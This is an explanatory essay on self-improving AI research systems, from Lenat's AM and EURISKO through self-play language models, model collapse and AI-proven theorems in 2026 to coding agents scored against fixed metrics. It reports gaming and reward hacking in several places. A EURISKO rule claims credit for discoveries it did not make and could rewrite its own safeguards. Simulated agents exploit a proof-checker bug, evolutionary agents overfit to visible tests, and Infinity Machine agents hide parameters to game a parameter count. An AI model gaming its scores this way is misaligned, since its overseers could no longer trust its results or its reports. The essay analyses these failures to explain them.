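AM started with 115 simple concepts, such as sets, equality and union. It stored each concept as a form with about 25 blanks, for its definition, examples, generalisations and so on, and most of the blanks were empty. Lenat also supplied about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. A heuristic could fill in a blank, create a new concept or add a task to a list. AM took the task with the highest score, worked on it for a while, and went back to the list. The score was

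score = √(sum of R²) / 1000 × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C)

- R is the rating of each reason for doing the task.
- A is the worth of the kind of action, such as checking or filling in.
- F is the worth of the blank.
- C is the worth of the concept.

The ratings and worths all run from 0 to 1,000, and AM capped the part before the multiplication sign at 1. Lenat's example is the task of checking examples of prime numbers. Its four reasons, rated 200, 300, 200 and 500, make the first part about 0.648. If the action is worth 100, the blank 700 and the concept 800, the second part is 630, and the task scores 408. AM would then spend up to about 41 seconds of computing time on it. Lenat calls the formula an ad hoc guess, but it worked well enough that he never changed it.

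A new concept began with roughly the average worth of the concepts it came from. If it proved useful, heuristics proposed more work on it.

AM reached the primes through a chain of such steps. One heuristic was to loosen any test that rarely succeeds. Two sets picked at random are almost never equal, so AM loosened equality to "has the same length as", a forerunner of number. Numbers led to multiplication, and then to its inverse, finding a number's divisors. Another heuristic was to look for inputs that give an operation an extreme result. This turned up the numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes. It also turned up numbers with unusually many divisors. Lenat worked out a small theory of these by hand, and later learned that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined them in 1915.

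Lenat reports in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts and theorems in one hour, including arithmetic and the fact that every number has only one set of prime factors. It could test a conjecture on examples but could not prove it. It found no new mathematics entirely on its own, and its best ideas led to results only when a person took over developing them.

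### Why AM slowed down

AM eventually stalled. Lenat's first explanation was that it never produced powerful new heuristics. It started with heuristics suited to sets but needed different ones by the time it was working on numbers. Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* also traces AM's limits to its failure to discover heuristics for the new fields it uncovered.

Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) added a second explanation. AM defined each concept with a short LISP program and made new concepts by changing those programs. LISP is closely related to mathematics, so a small change to a short definition often gave another sensible concept. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives a list of lists. But the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to definitions that long seldom produced anything useful.

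AM therefore ran out of problems it could learn from, and stalled. Customers would not have helped much, since there was no market for elementary number theory, but a mathematician might have helped. Lenat thought the best remedies were a more suitable programming language and a good way for a human expert to work with the program.

It is hard to tell how much of AM's early success came from the program itself. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM to illustrate a wider problem. They thought AI research relied on large, impressive programs without always stating the theory behind them, and they found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure". Lenat's thesis gives this complaint some support. He wrote that many heuristics were interwoven in the code, so he could not easily trace what each one contributed. He also conceded that the heuristics and starting concepts "encode" AM's discoveries in some sense.

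The experiments Lenat managed to run suggest that AM was not just following a hidden script. When he gave every concept the same starting worth, AM did noticeably worse but did not collapse. When he added a couple of dozen geometry concepts, it was almost as productive in geometry as it had been with sets. But when he removed just the concept of equality, it never found numbers.

In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) observed that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed. Scoring how interesting a concept is remains a research problem. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) built an environment in which AI systems can define concepts and prove theorems. They used it to study how to generate such scores automatically instead of writing them by hand.

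### EURISKO and the rules that rewrote rules

If AM had lacked new heuristics, the obvious next step was to write a program that could discover them. Lenat's EURISKO stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so one heuristic could modify another. At first these modifications gave terrible results. Each heuristic was two large blocks of code, an "if" and a "then", some more than a page long. Over six years Lenat broke them into dozens of smaller labelled parts. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the modifications began to produce valid rules.

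In one case, EURISKO had a heuristic that had worked many times and another for generalising anything that often worked. It generalised the first by changing an "and" in its conditions to an "or". EURISKO then considered the new version much more often, but it was useful no more often than the original. EURISKO deleted it, wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, and tested each one. Two survived, one in modified form.

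EURISKO did learn something about how to do research, but not much. In about 500 hours of work on sets and numbers, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, but discovered no powerful new heuristic specific to either field. Lenat suspected that great mathematicians had left little there for a shallow search to find.

Lenat had more success in a field that few people had explored. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how EURISKO was applied to Traveller, a game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on an imaginary budget of one trillion credits. A single ship involves about 50 design factors. EURISKO simulated battles between fleets and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. It started from Lenat's fleet of 20 large ships, which resembled what most players would bring, and ended with 96 ships,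 most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons.

The fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left EURISKO with 81 ships and its opponent with 15. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a fleet that was mostly very fast and had no armour.

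Search was the only thing EURISKO did largely by itself, although these wins are sometimes credited to the machine alone. Lenat went through the results after every 12 hours or so of computing, usually in the morning, deleting rules he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit and EURISKO 40 percent, and wrote that neither could have won without the other. The project also had outside funding from the Office of Naval Research, ARPA and Xerox.

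Many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes in the rules. Under the 1981 rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut the number of people on board to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on each, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. This worked in the tournament because the simulation used the same rules, but it was worthless as naval engineering. The organisers could close loopholes once they had seen them used, but a program playing only against itself would have gone on exploiting them.

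Lenat inferred a more general limit from this kind of work. A program that experiments in a simulation of Newton's physics might discover Newton's laws, but it could not discover Einstein's.

EURISKO rated its own heuristics on a scale up to 1,000, and one new rule quickly climbed to 999. Lenat couldn't see what was so good about it, so he monitored it. He found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers, even though it had contributed nothing. This is an example of Goodhart's law. Credit for discoveries was a reasonable proxy for a rule's usefulness until a rule could get the credit without making the discovery.

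The trick was hard to prevent because EURISKO's rules could change any part of its code, including any safeguards Lenat added. He finally set aside a small section of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

### AlphaZero's fixed rules

AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program from 2017, could not have cheated in this way, because its network chose moves but could not alter the program that applied the rules and recorded the winner. It also did not need AM's scores for interest. Each game produced new positions to learn from, and its opponent improved at the same rate as it did, so the games stayed suitably difficult.

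Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), an overview of self-improving AI on a Chinese news site, emphasises that AlphaZero could not question the rules and rewards that people had set for it. This was not a handicap in chess, where the rules define a win. Lenat's programs had the harder job of deciding what was worth finding, and mathematics has no comparable rules for judging which concepts are worthwhile.

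### Language models that write their own exercises

Two systems from 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, applied self-play to language models. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers, describe the approach. Developers start with a single trained model and no exercises written by people. R-Zero then runs a loop:

1. One copy of the model, the Challenger, writes problems.
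2. Another copy, the Solver, tries to solve them.
3. The Solver earns a reward for good answers, and the Challenger earns one for problems at the edge of what the Solver can do.
4. Training adjusts both copies, and the loop begins again with harder problems.

The edge matters because the Solver learns little from very easy or very hard problems. If it solves a problem in all ten attempts, it has nothing left to learn from that problem. If it fails all ten times, it has no good attempt to learn from. If it succeeds five times, training can reinforce what the successful attempts did differently.

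"Zero" refers only to the exercises. The starting model had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which AM and AlphaZero did not use. Nobody buys the exercises, so funding has to come from a research budget.

Chen and colleagues report that this kind of self-play works very well when a program can check the answers. Agent0, a follow-up from late 2025, extended it from puzzles to tasks that require software tools. Systems from 2026 have used it to write code that answers geographical questions, to prove theorems with a proof checker, and to generate hard mathematics problems. Other successors try to do without a checker. G-Zero, for example, rewards a model according to how predictions shift between two models.

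However, the exercises tend to get worse over repeated rounds. Jacob Dineen and colleagues found that the problem-writing copy settles on a narrow range of exercises that reliably earn it a reward, which leaves the solver with little new to learn. AM also ran out of useful problems, though because its concepts became unwieldy rather than because its problems became repetitive.

Sophia Xiao Pu and colleagues conclude that self-play normally collapses unless developers control both which examples get into the training data and what ties the reward to reality.

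Even a correct reward does not guarantee steady progress. Jianzhe Lin trained models to write code and rewarded them only when the code was correct. The share of problems they solved at the first attempt rose and then fell within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. Two standard methods of keeping a model from drifting too far did not prevent the decline. Customer feedback would not have prevented it either, since the reward was already accurate and the fault lay in the training process. This kind of failure is at least easy to see, because the system's own score falls.

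### Rewarding confident mistakes

A failure that raises the score is more dangerous. Many research tasks have no program that can check the answer, so it is tempting to let the model grade itself, for example by answering a question several times and treating the most common answer as correct.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers "Sydney" eight times and "Canberra" twice. If training rewards the majority answer, the next version may say "Sydney" every time. Training would then have made the model more consistent while lowering its accuracy from 20 percent to zero.

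Chen and colleagues call this the self-confirming loop. They cite Chuyi Tan and colleagues, who found that rewards linked to a model's confidence give too much credit to its most confident mistakes. The same can happen with questions about images. Shravan Venkatraman and colleagues found that models rewarded for consistent answers could learn to give them while relying too little on the image. The consistency then came partly from assumptions about what such questions usually involve.

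EURISKO's credit-claiming rule had to alter the program's records, but a self-confirming loop can arise without any tampering. The same model solves the problems and grades the answers, so it makes the same errors in both roles.

Self-grading can still help. Tony Lee and Percy Liang gave a model questions without answers, had it check its own solutions, and trained it on those that passed. The model improved at mathematics, science and coding. This can work when checking a solution is easier than finding one, or when the model is right more often than not. The gains do not show that the process can continue indefinitely, because each round also trains the model on errors that the check missed.

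Tests that a model writes for its own code have a similar weakness. Zhangyi Hu and colleagues found that when a model writes both a program and its tests, the tests often contain errors that match those in the program. Their system improves the code and the tests together, using each to find errors in the other. Running the code still gives the model some information it did not make up, but it can't reveal a requirement missing from both the code and the tests.

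### Model collapse and the reply

A related problem, model collapse, arises when developers train a model on the output of earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models repeatedly trained this way lose the rare parts of the original data and then degenerate.

Rare topics can disappear by chance when a model learns only from another model's output. Suppose one in every 1,000 sentences a model writes is about a certain rare disease, and its successor learns only from a random sample of 1,000 of the model's sentences. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. If that happens, the successor has no examples of the disease, and neither will any model trained only on its output. A larger sample would probably include this disease but could still miss a rarer one.

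The usual response to collapse is to keep real data in the training set. If every generation also trains on the original sentences, mentions of the disease keep reappearing. Jingwei Chen's theory of collapse includes this among several ways to restore lost variety, along with looking up outside documents and rewarding a model for varied output. Other researchers have found specific causes they can fix. Xulu Zhang and colleagues, for instance, trained image generators on pictures the generators had made, after bringing accumulated errors under control.

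Hector Zenil, however, has argued that a system degenerates if the share of outside information it learns from shrinks towards zero. This is a strong argument against a system that eventually learns only from itself, but a much weaker one against a system that always gets a small, steady supply of outside information.

Chen and colleagues conclude that purely closed loops degrade, but that no practical system has to run one. They report that nobody has worked out how little outside grounding is enough. They rank proof checkers as the most reliable check, followed by running code against tests, models trained to judge, and a model's own confidence. They also noticed a pattern in the literature that systems improve themselves most where the checks are strongest, but they don't present it as a measured law.

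In this debate, "outside" mostly means outside the model, not outside the company. A proof checker or a computer that runs code provides grounding, and a lab could keep both in its data centre without speaking to a customer. The survey's conclusion is therefore weaker evidence for Reed's view than it appears. It raises serious doubts about a lab whose models judge one another's unverifiable ideas, but hardly any about a lab that works on problems with reliable checkers.

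One experiment suggests that a little grounding can have a large effect. Bentley DeVilling had models from three companies criticise and revise their own answers for ten rounds. The amount that changed from one round to the next fell by 55 percent, as the models increasingly reworded what they had already written. A single verification step in the third round was enough to make the answers change more again. But ten rounds is a short test, and the models were not being retrained, so the result doesn't show how often a lab would have to check a system that trains on its own output for months.

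A loop with accurate rewards and varied exercises can still be directed at a question that is no longer worth answering. Chen and colleagues consider this harder to detect than the other failures, because a falling score or a shrinking range of exercises is visible inside the loop, while noticing a stale goal requires a standard other than the loop's own.

A user could interrupt AM and tell it, for example, that sets were more interesting than numbers. When someone did, AM went back to sets and produced routine facts about finite ones, but never reached the idea of an infinite set. The results were much better when the user supplied concepts from geometry and directed AM to work on them instead.

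## AI mathematics, where there is almost no market

AM needed a mathematician to steer it and could not prove anything it conjectured. Fifty years later, AI systems are proving theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called 6 October 2026 surely one of the biggest days in mathematical history. If research without demand tends to stall, pure mathematics should be among the first fields to stall, because universities and governments pay mathematicians but hardly anybody buys a theorem.

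### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On that day OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026). The manuscripts solve or make progress on 372 of the problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63 percent of the 372 were solved in full and another 27 percent were solved in special cases.

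In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) puts the proof at 17.4 million lines of code. OpenAI then settled how fast a computer can multiply two large n-by-n grids of numbers. Its October papers had included a method that takes about n^2.25 steps, and the new proof shows that no method can do fundamentally better. This contradicted many experts, who had been extremely confident that the true exponent was 2, as Aaronson recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026).

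None of this needed a buyer. OpenAI paid for the October results itself, and says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that testing its models on mathematics helps it develop tools for science. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, attempting all 4,000 problems on the list cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Training the model costs much more, though, and AI companies raise that money from investors and customers who mostly want something other than theorems.

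OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had broken the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. About 45 percent of the released papers came with code that a computer can check, but the three withdrawn papers did not.

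### What a proof checker guarantees

Most of that code is in Lean, a programming language for stating and proving theorems. Lean's small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. A sign error like OpenAI's would normally make the kernel reject the proof.

Without such a checker, a lab needs outside experts. In February 2026 OpenAI tried ten research problems set by leading mathematicians, and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Until recently, formal proofs took too much labour to be a practical alternative. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took people about 20 years of work (Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). In September 2026 an Anthropic model wrote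 a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. A model can now write part of a proof, check it with Lean and revise whatever Lean rejects, without feedback from outside the data centre.

The kernel itself can contain bugs, and people found several in 2026. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the main defences. Lean's users run important proofs through several independent checkers, hoping that no two share a bug. Breitner also wrote a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness, and mathematicians used it on the Riemann hypothesis. He has not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. But agents in the simulated conference that Genewein and colleagues described exploited a bug in their proof checker, so a lab would be unwise to rely on good behaviour.

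Even a perfect kernel can't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number that is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. It would be more dangerous to add a condition that no numbers satisfy, because the statement would then be trivially true and Lean would accept a proof of it.

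In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything. In most cases an expert can spot such a gap quickly, since reading a statement is far easier than reading a proof. It is harder when the statement depends on thousands of lines of new definitions. The start-up Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem known for its very long proof, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what Axiom's version means. Xena's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it, presumably because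 a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false.

Lean can do nearly all the error correction inside a lab, but someone who knows the intended theorem still has to read the formal statement to check that it matches. A proof that passes Lean also doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving.

### Where the problems came from

Mathematicians had already decided that for most of the theorems of 2026, often long before AI could help.

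| Problem | What it asks | Who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 |
| Exponent of matrix multiplication | How fast a computer can multiply large grids of numbers | Volker Strassen's work, late 1960s |
| VP versus VNP | Whether one formula for a grid of numbers takes far more arithmetic than a similar one | Leslie Valiant, late 1970s |
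| Unique Games Conjecture | Whether many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately | Subhash Khot, 2002 |
| Unitary synthesis problem | Whether a quantum computer could perform any operation quickly with the right look-up table | Scott Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg, 2007 |

These problems came out of other research. Riemann was studying how many primes there are below a given number, and after a few attempts to prove his hypothesis he put it aside because he did not need it for his immediate purpose. Later mathematicians showed that the question mattered by working out what would follow if he was right, and they learned how hard it was when they failed to prove it. In *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, Häggström (2026) reports that he had tried and failed to solve at least five of the problems in OpenAI's release in the 1990s and early 2000s.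 By the time OpenAI drew up its list, decades of such effort had shown which questions were important.

AI companies still rely on this judgement when they present their results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) describes its problems as being of substantial interest to their mathematical communities. The research organisation Epoch AI grades the significance of the unsolved problems in its benchmark by asking mathematicians, according to *About FrontierMath*. Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that, on the same day, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that VP and VNP differ. This coincidence is much less surprising if both companies were working through the same famous problems than if each company's models had been choosing their own questions.

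The proofs also build on human methods. In *Cited by AGI*, DePue counted 9,399 human authors in the bibliographies of the 722 manuscripts. Paul Erdős, who was known for posing problems as well as solving them, appears in 52 manuscripts. Citations are a rough measure of dependence. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found the citations in the paper on it often irrelevant. But bibliographies also omit uncited work that the model absorbed in training.

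### Can AI systems pose good problems?

Computers have generated conjectures for decades. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti produced many about networks. One was that the average distance between two points in a connected network never exceeds the size of the largest set of points with no direct links among them. Fan Chung proved it in *The average distance and the independence number* (1988). But mathematicians decided which of Graffiti's conjectures were worth their time, much as Lenat picked the interesting parts of AM's output.

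Today's models have far more information about what mathematicians care about. AI systems have ranked the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, and Leech and colleagues count 90 of these as solved by OpenAI's model. This is some evidence that models can identify good problems, although people had already posed and discussed the ranked problems at length.

Models can also invent new ideas on the way to a goal. According to Moshkovitz, the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture uses "a completely new bizarre code", built by a complicated recursive construction. OpenAI's model could test a new concept by whether it helped to complete the proof. AM had no comparable way to find out whether its concepts were useful, because it was not trying to prove anything.

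Some follow-up problems take little taste to find. The proofs that VP and VNP differ show that the harder formula needs more steps than any polynomial, but the best known method takes about 2ⁿ, so an obvious next task is to close that gap. The solution to the unitary synthesis problem shows that the right look-up table exists but gives no efficient way to build it, so someone could now ask for an efficient method. A program could produce questions like these from almost any new theorem. AM's decline suggests that a long chain of such variations might become less interesting as it goes on, but AM had neither a proof checker nor a modern model's knowledge of the literature.

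In the search for elliptic curves of high rank, each record gives researchers a new target to beat, although nobody knows whether ranks have a limit. An elliptic curve is a kind of cubic equation, and its rank measures how many independent solutions in fractions it has. In 2024 the mathematicians Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank at least 29, and AI-assisted searches have since gone higher. People chose the goal here too, and those searches used a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006.

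Moshkovitz imagines a future that is "heavenly if you have vision" or creative ideas, which AI could help check and carry out. Aaronson writes that everyone in mathematics who cared about solving "crisply-stated problems" is now in the same position. Both remarks suggest that choosing questions is becoming a larger part of a mathematician's work, but they are not evidence that AI systems will stay bad at choosing them.

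### When a solved problem is a proxy

Some people who had wanted these problems solved were displeased. *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance site 金融界, reports that a volunteer group of professional mathematicians urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI, saying that mathematicians had not asked for this work. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, reposted the group's statement.

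Mathematicians had been asking for proofs of these conjectures for decades. But many valued the conjectures partly because trying to prove one usually taught people something. A solved problem was a good proxy for better understanding as long as people had to understand a proof to find it. AI has weakened that link, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help, and Aaronson wrote the day after the release that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far.

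In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that formal proofs are not worth much if nobody uses them. In February the company Math, Inc. used AI to complete a formal proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions before the team already working on one had finished. The proof passed the checker, but the code was of little use to the people who were supposed to build on it. The original team tried to clean it up and eventually decided it was better to throw it away and start again, with help from AI.

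Other results have been more useful to people. Avigad and colleagues praise OpenAI's work on the unit distance problem, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, and Anthropic's work on the function in the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians understood both results and built on them. But a lab that only counted accepted proofs could not tell which of its results were useful. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops on understanding AI results, which would provide some of that missing feedback.

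### How long the stock could last

AI mathematics in 2026 progressed without buyers and, apart from checks on the statements, largely without outsiders correcting its errors. It still relied on outsiders to choose problems, but they had done so in advance, so an AI lab that lost contact with mathematicians tomorrow could keep using their list.

How quickly the list of problems would run out depends on how fast models improve. OpenAI's model solved or made progress on about 9 percent of its 4,000 problems, which Leech and colleagues contrast with a rate of 45 percent in an earlier OpenAI announcement. If each new model dealt with a fixed share of the remaining problems, about 2,500 would be left after five models at the 9 percent rate, and about 200 at the 45 percent rate. With a new model every four months, the higher rate would nearly exhaust the list in less than two years.

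Xena's *FLT* (2026) notes that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem completed a well-known set of 100 formalisation challenges that had lasted 20 years. Those challenges were all known theorems, and the people who formalise mathematics have since moved on to the much larger goal of formalising all of it. Open problems are also easier to replenish than a fixed list suggests. *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection started by Google DeepMind, invites anyone to add conjectures in Lean and to correct misstated ones. An isolated lab would lose these additions and corrections, and would have to depend on the questions its own proofs raised.

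Few other fields could keep an isolated lab busy for even two years. A drug company, for example, has no list of 4,000 precisely stated questions whose answers a computer can check, and most of its important questions are about what will happen in a patient's body.

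## Agents that improve code against a fixed score

Code needs more real-world feedback than theorems do, but less than drugs. A lab can run a program and measure its speed or count the tests it passes without waiting for patients or customers. But these measurements are often only proxies for what people want from the program, and someone has to choose them.

Many research agents improve code by repeatedly proposing a change, running the new version, scoring it, and keeping it if it is better. Unlike models that grade their own answers, these agents work towards a score that someone else has fixed.

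### AlphaEvolve in Google's data centres

The best-known of these agents is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a function that scores any version.
2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with other versions and their scores.
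3. A language model proposes edits.
4. A computer runs the edited program and scores it, often starting with easy tests so that bad versions drop out cheaply.
5. Promising versions go into the database, and the loop returns to step 2.

The tests can be slow, since AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing to test a single version of the code. But they have to run on a computer, so Novikov and colleagues rule out tasks that need manual experiments.

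One program that AlphaEvolve improved assigns jobs to the machines in Google's data centres. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the new version recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources. By then Google had used it for more than a year, on jobs that did not exist when AlphaEvolve found it, so the gain held outside the original tests. Google chose the problem, paid for the search and got the benefit.

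AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent. These figures imply that the calculation took up about 5 percent of training time, so even an instant version would have saved no more than that. Larger savings would have to come from other parts of training, and someone would have to choose those parts and write new scoring functions for them.

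Google has kept finding such problems. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the agent had taken two days to find better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. Outside companies use the agent too. FM Logistic used it to find routes 10.4 percent more efficient than its previous ones. Google Cloud asks these customers to supply the starting program and the scoring function.

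The improvements that similar agents find do not always hold up on hidden tests. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four systems that use this kind of loop. They rescored some of the programs written for programming contests on hidden tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted their programs to the visible tests on at least 30 percent of the problems. On one problem, a system lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests although its visible score had risen.

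Scores also tended to make one big jump during a run and then level off. About 30 percent of the lines that the agents added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. Pelleriti and colleagues took 15 programs from partway through runs on mathematical tasks and adjusted only their numerical settings. With 24 tests each, 13 matched or beat the best program from the whole run. Much of the later search therefore achieved little that simple tuning could not. Each run had only 100 steps, though, so scores might have jumped again in a longer one.

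### A faster program and a better agent

Anthropic repeatedly tests how much Claude models can speed up training code, and the speedup rose from about 3 times to about 52 times across successive models in under a year. Anthropic sets the goal and the correctness checks in advance, so the test covers how models search for improvements but not how they choose what to improve.

Each model in the test started from the original code, so the results do not show one loop that kept improving its own work. Later models did better because Anthropic had improved its models in the meantime, with the outside help that a company with customers gets. The test also does not measure whether the same changes would speed up other training code.

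AIDE², built by the AI company Weco, is closer to a loop that improves itself. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe how one agent rewrote another for eight days without human help. The first agent could change how the second searched for solutions and what it remembered, but not the underlying language model, so this is a much narrower kind of self-improvement than training a better model.

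Weco chose the tasks, which included training machine-learning models and writing programs for hard scheduling-type puzzles. It also wrote two scores for each task. The agent under test received a public score while it worked, and AIDE² then graded its final answer on data withheld from the agent. Every version had the same budget for each task, so none could win by spending more.

AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the hidden grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own research agent, which took two years of human work, scored 0.749. Many of the changes dealt with familiar engineering problems. For example, the final version kept several approaches going instead of always refining the current best, and used much shorter prompts.

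The gains also held on four outside benchmarks that were not used in the selection. The final agent matched or beat Weco's own agent on all four, including a weather forecasting benchmark unlike any of the tasks AIDE² had used. But an earlier version beat the final one on two of the four, so some of the later progress on Weco's grade did not carry over to those two benchmarks.

Srikanth and colleagues also tested for reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. They had the agents speed up small pieces of code, then put the results into full training programs to see how much of the speedup remained. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55 percent to 32 percent over the eight days, although AIDE² had not selected for a lower rate. The test had only 38 cases, so the drop is about nine cases.

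The most important question for recursive self-improvement is whether a better agent is also better at improving agents. Weco tested this by having an improved version do the rewriting and comparing it with the original agent. After three runs of 50 steps each, the average grades were 0.780 for the improved version and 0.782 for the original. This is no evidence of acceleration, but three runs are too few to rule it out, and Weco found more runs too expensive.

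### Picking a winner with a noisy score

Srikanth and colleagues warn that a bad rewrite can get a high score by luck and then become the starting point for every later rewrite.

Suppose a lab tests 1,000 candidate programs whose true values follow a bell curve. If the score measured true value perfectly, the top-scoring program's true value would average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean.

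Now suppose that each score also contains a random error, independent of the true value and equally variable. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the highest of them averages 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. On average, half of that is error, so the winner's true value is only about 2.3. Even without any cheating, the winner's score would typically fall by half if the lab tested it again.

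The lab could reduce this kind of error without outside help. Averaging four measurements of each candidate would halve the error and raise the winner's true value to about 2.9. AIDE² also averages several runs of each task.

Averaging helps much less when large errors are more common than in a bell curve. Suppose 1 percent of candidates happen to trigger a scoring bug that adds 10 to their scores but nothing to their value. About ten of the 1,000 candidates would benefit, and one of them would almost always win.

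| How the lab scores 1,000 candidates | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|
| Perfect score | 3.2 |
| Average of four noisy measurements | 2.9 |
| One noisy measurement | 2.3 |
| One noisy measurement, with the bug | 1.1 |

With the bug, testing 1,000 candidates is no better on average than testing 30, because the smaller search would usually miss the bug. Taking four measurements would raise the result only to about 1.3, since the bug would affect every one. In more extreme cases, where huge errors are far more common than equally huge improvements, the winning score keeps rising as the search grows, while the winner's true value falls back towards the average. More computing cannot fix this, so the lab needs a different test or someone to check what the winning program is doing.

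### Mending the score

The Infinity Machine, a research agent built by an independent researcher, repeatedly needed this kind of attention. Ganesan (2026) reports in *Infinity Machine* that the agent improved on published results for several problems in quantum information, for about $180 in total AI usage. Ganesan chose those problems and wrote the programs that scored them.

The agents exploited lenient scoring four times, usually within a single round. One task was to design the smallest neural network that could add two ten-digit numbers. One agent found a genuine design with five adjustable numbers, or parameters. Another then reduced the count to one by writing the other four into the program as constants, which the scoring program did not count. Ganesan changed the counting rule. In two of the four cases, the agents had described the loophole in their notes or reports, so reading these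 was an easy way to catch it.

A score can also stop progress if its maximum is set too low. In a task to reduce the energy used by part of a computer chip, agents reached the maximum score in their first runs by cutting energy use to less than half the original. Later runs could not raise the score, and one agent returned its starting design unchanged. Ganesan then extended the scale, and this new target was all the agents needed from outside to cut the remaining energy use by more than half again. The final design did almost as well on hidden test data, though these results came from computer models, not measurements of a real chip.

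Ganesan also tried letting agents choose the problem and write the scoring program themselves. For one run, Ganesan named a table of records for sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put any list of a given length in order, and an agent chose the length to work on. Networks with fewer comparisons are better, but the agent's program gave them lower scores. A network with 179 comparisons would have beaten the record of 180, but it would have scored 0.36 against the record's 0.45. The automatic checks and an agent that audited the task both missed the mistake. It did no harm because the search found no network that beat the record. All three of these autonomous runs tied existing records.

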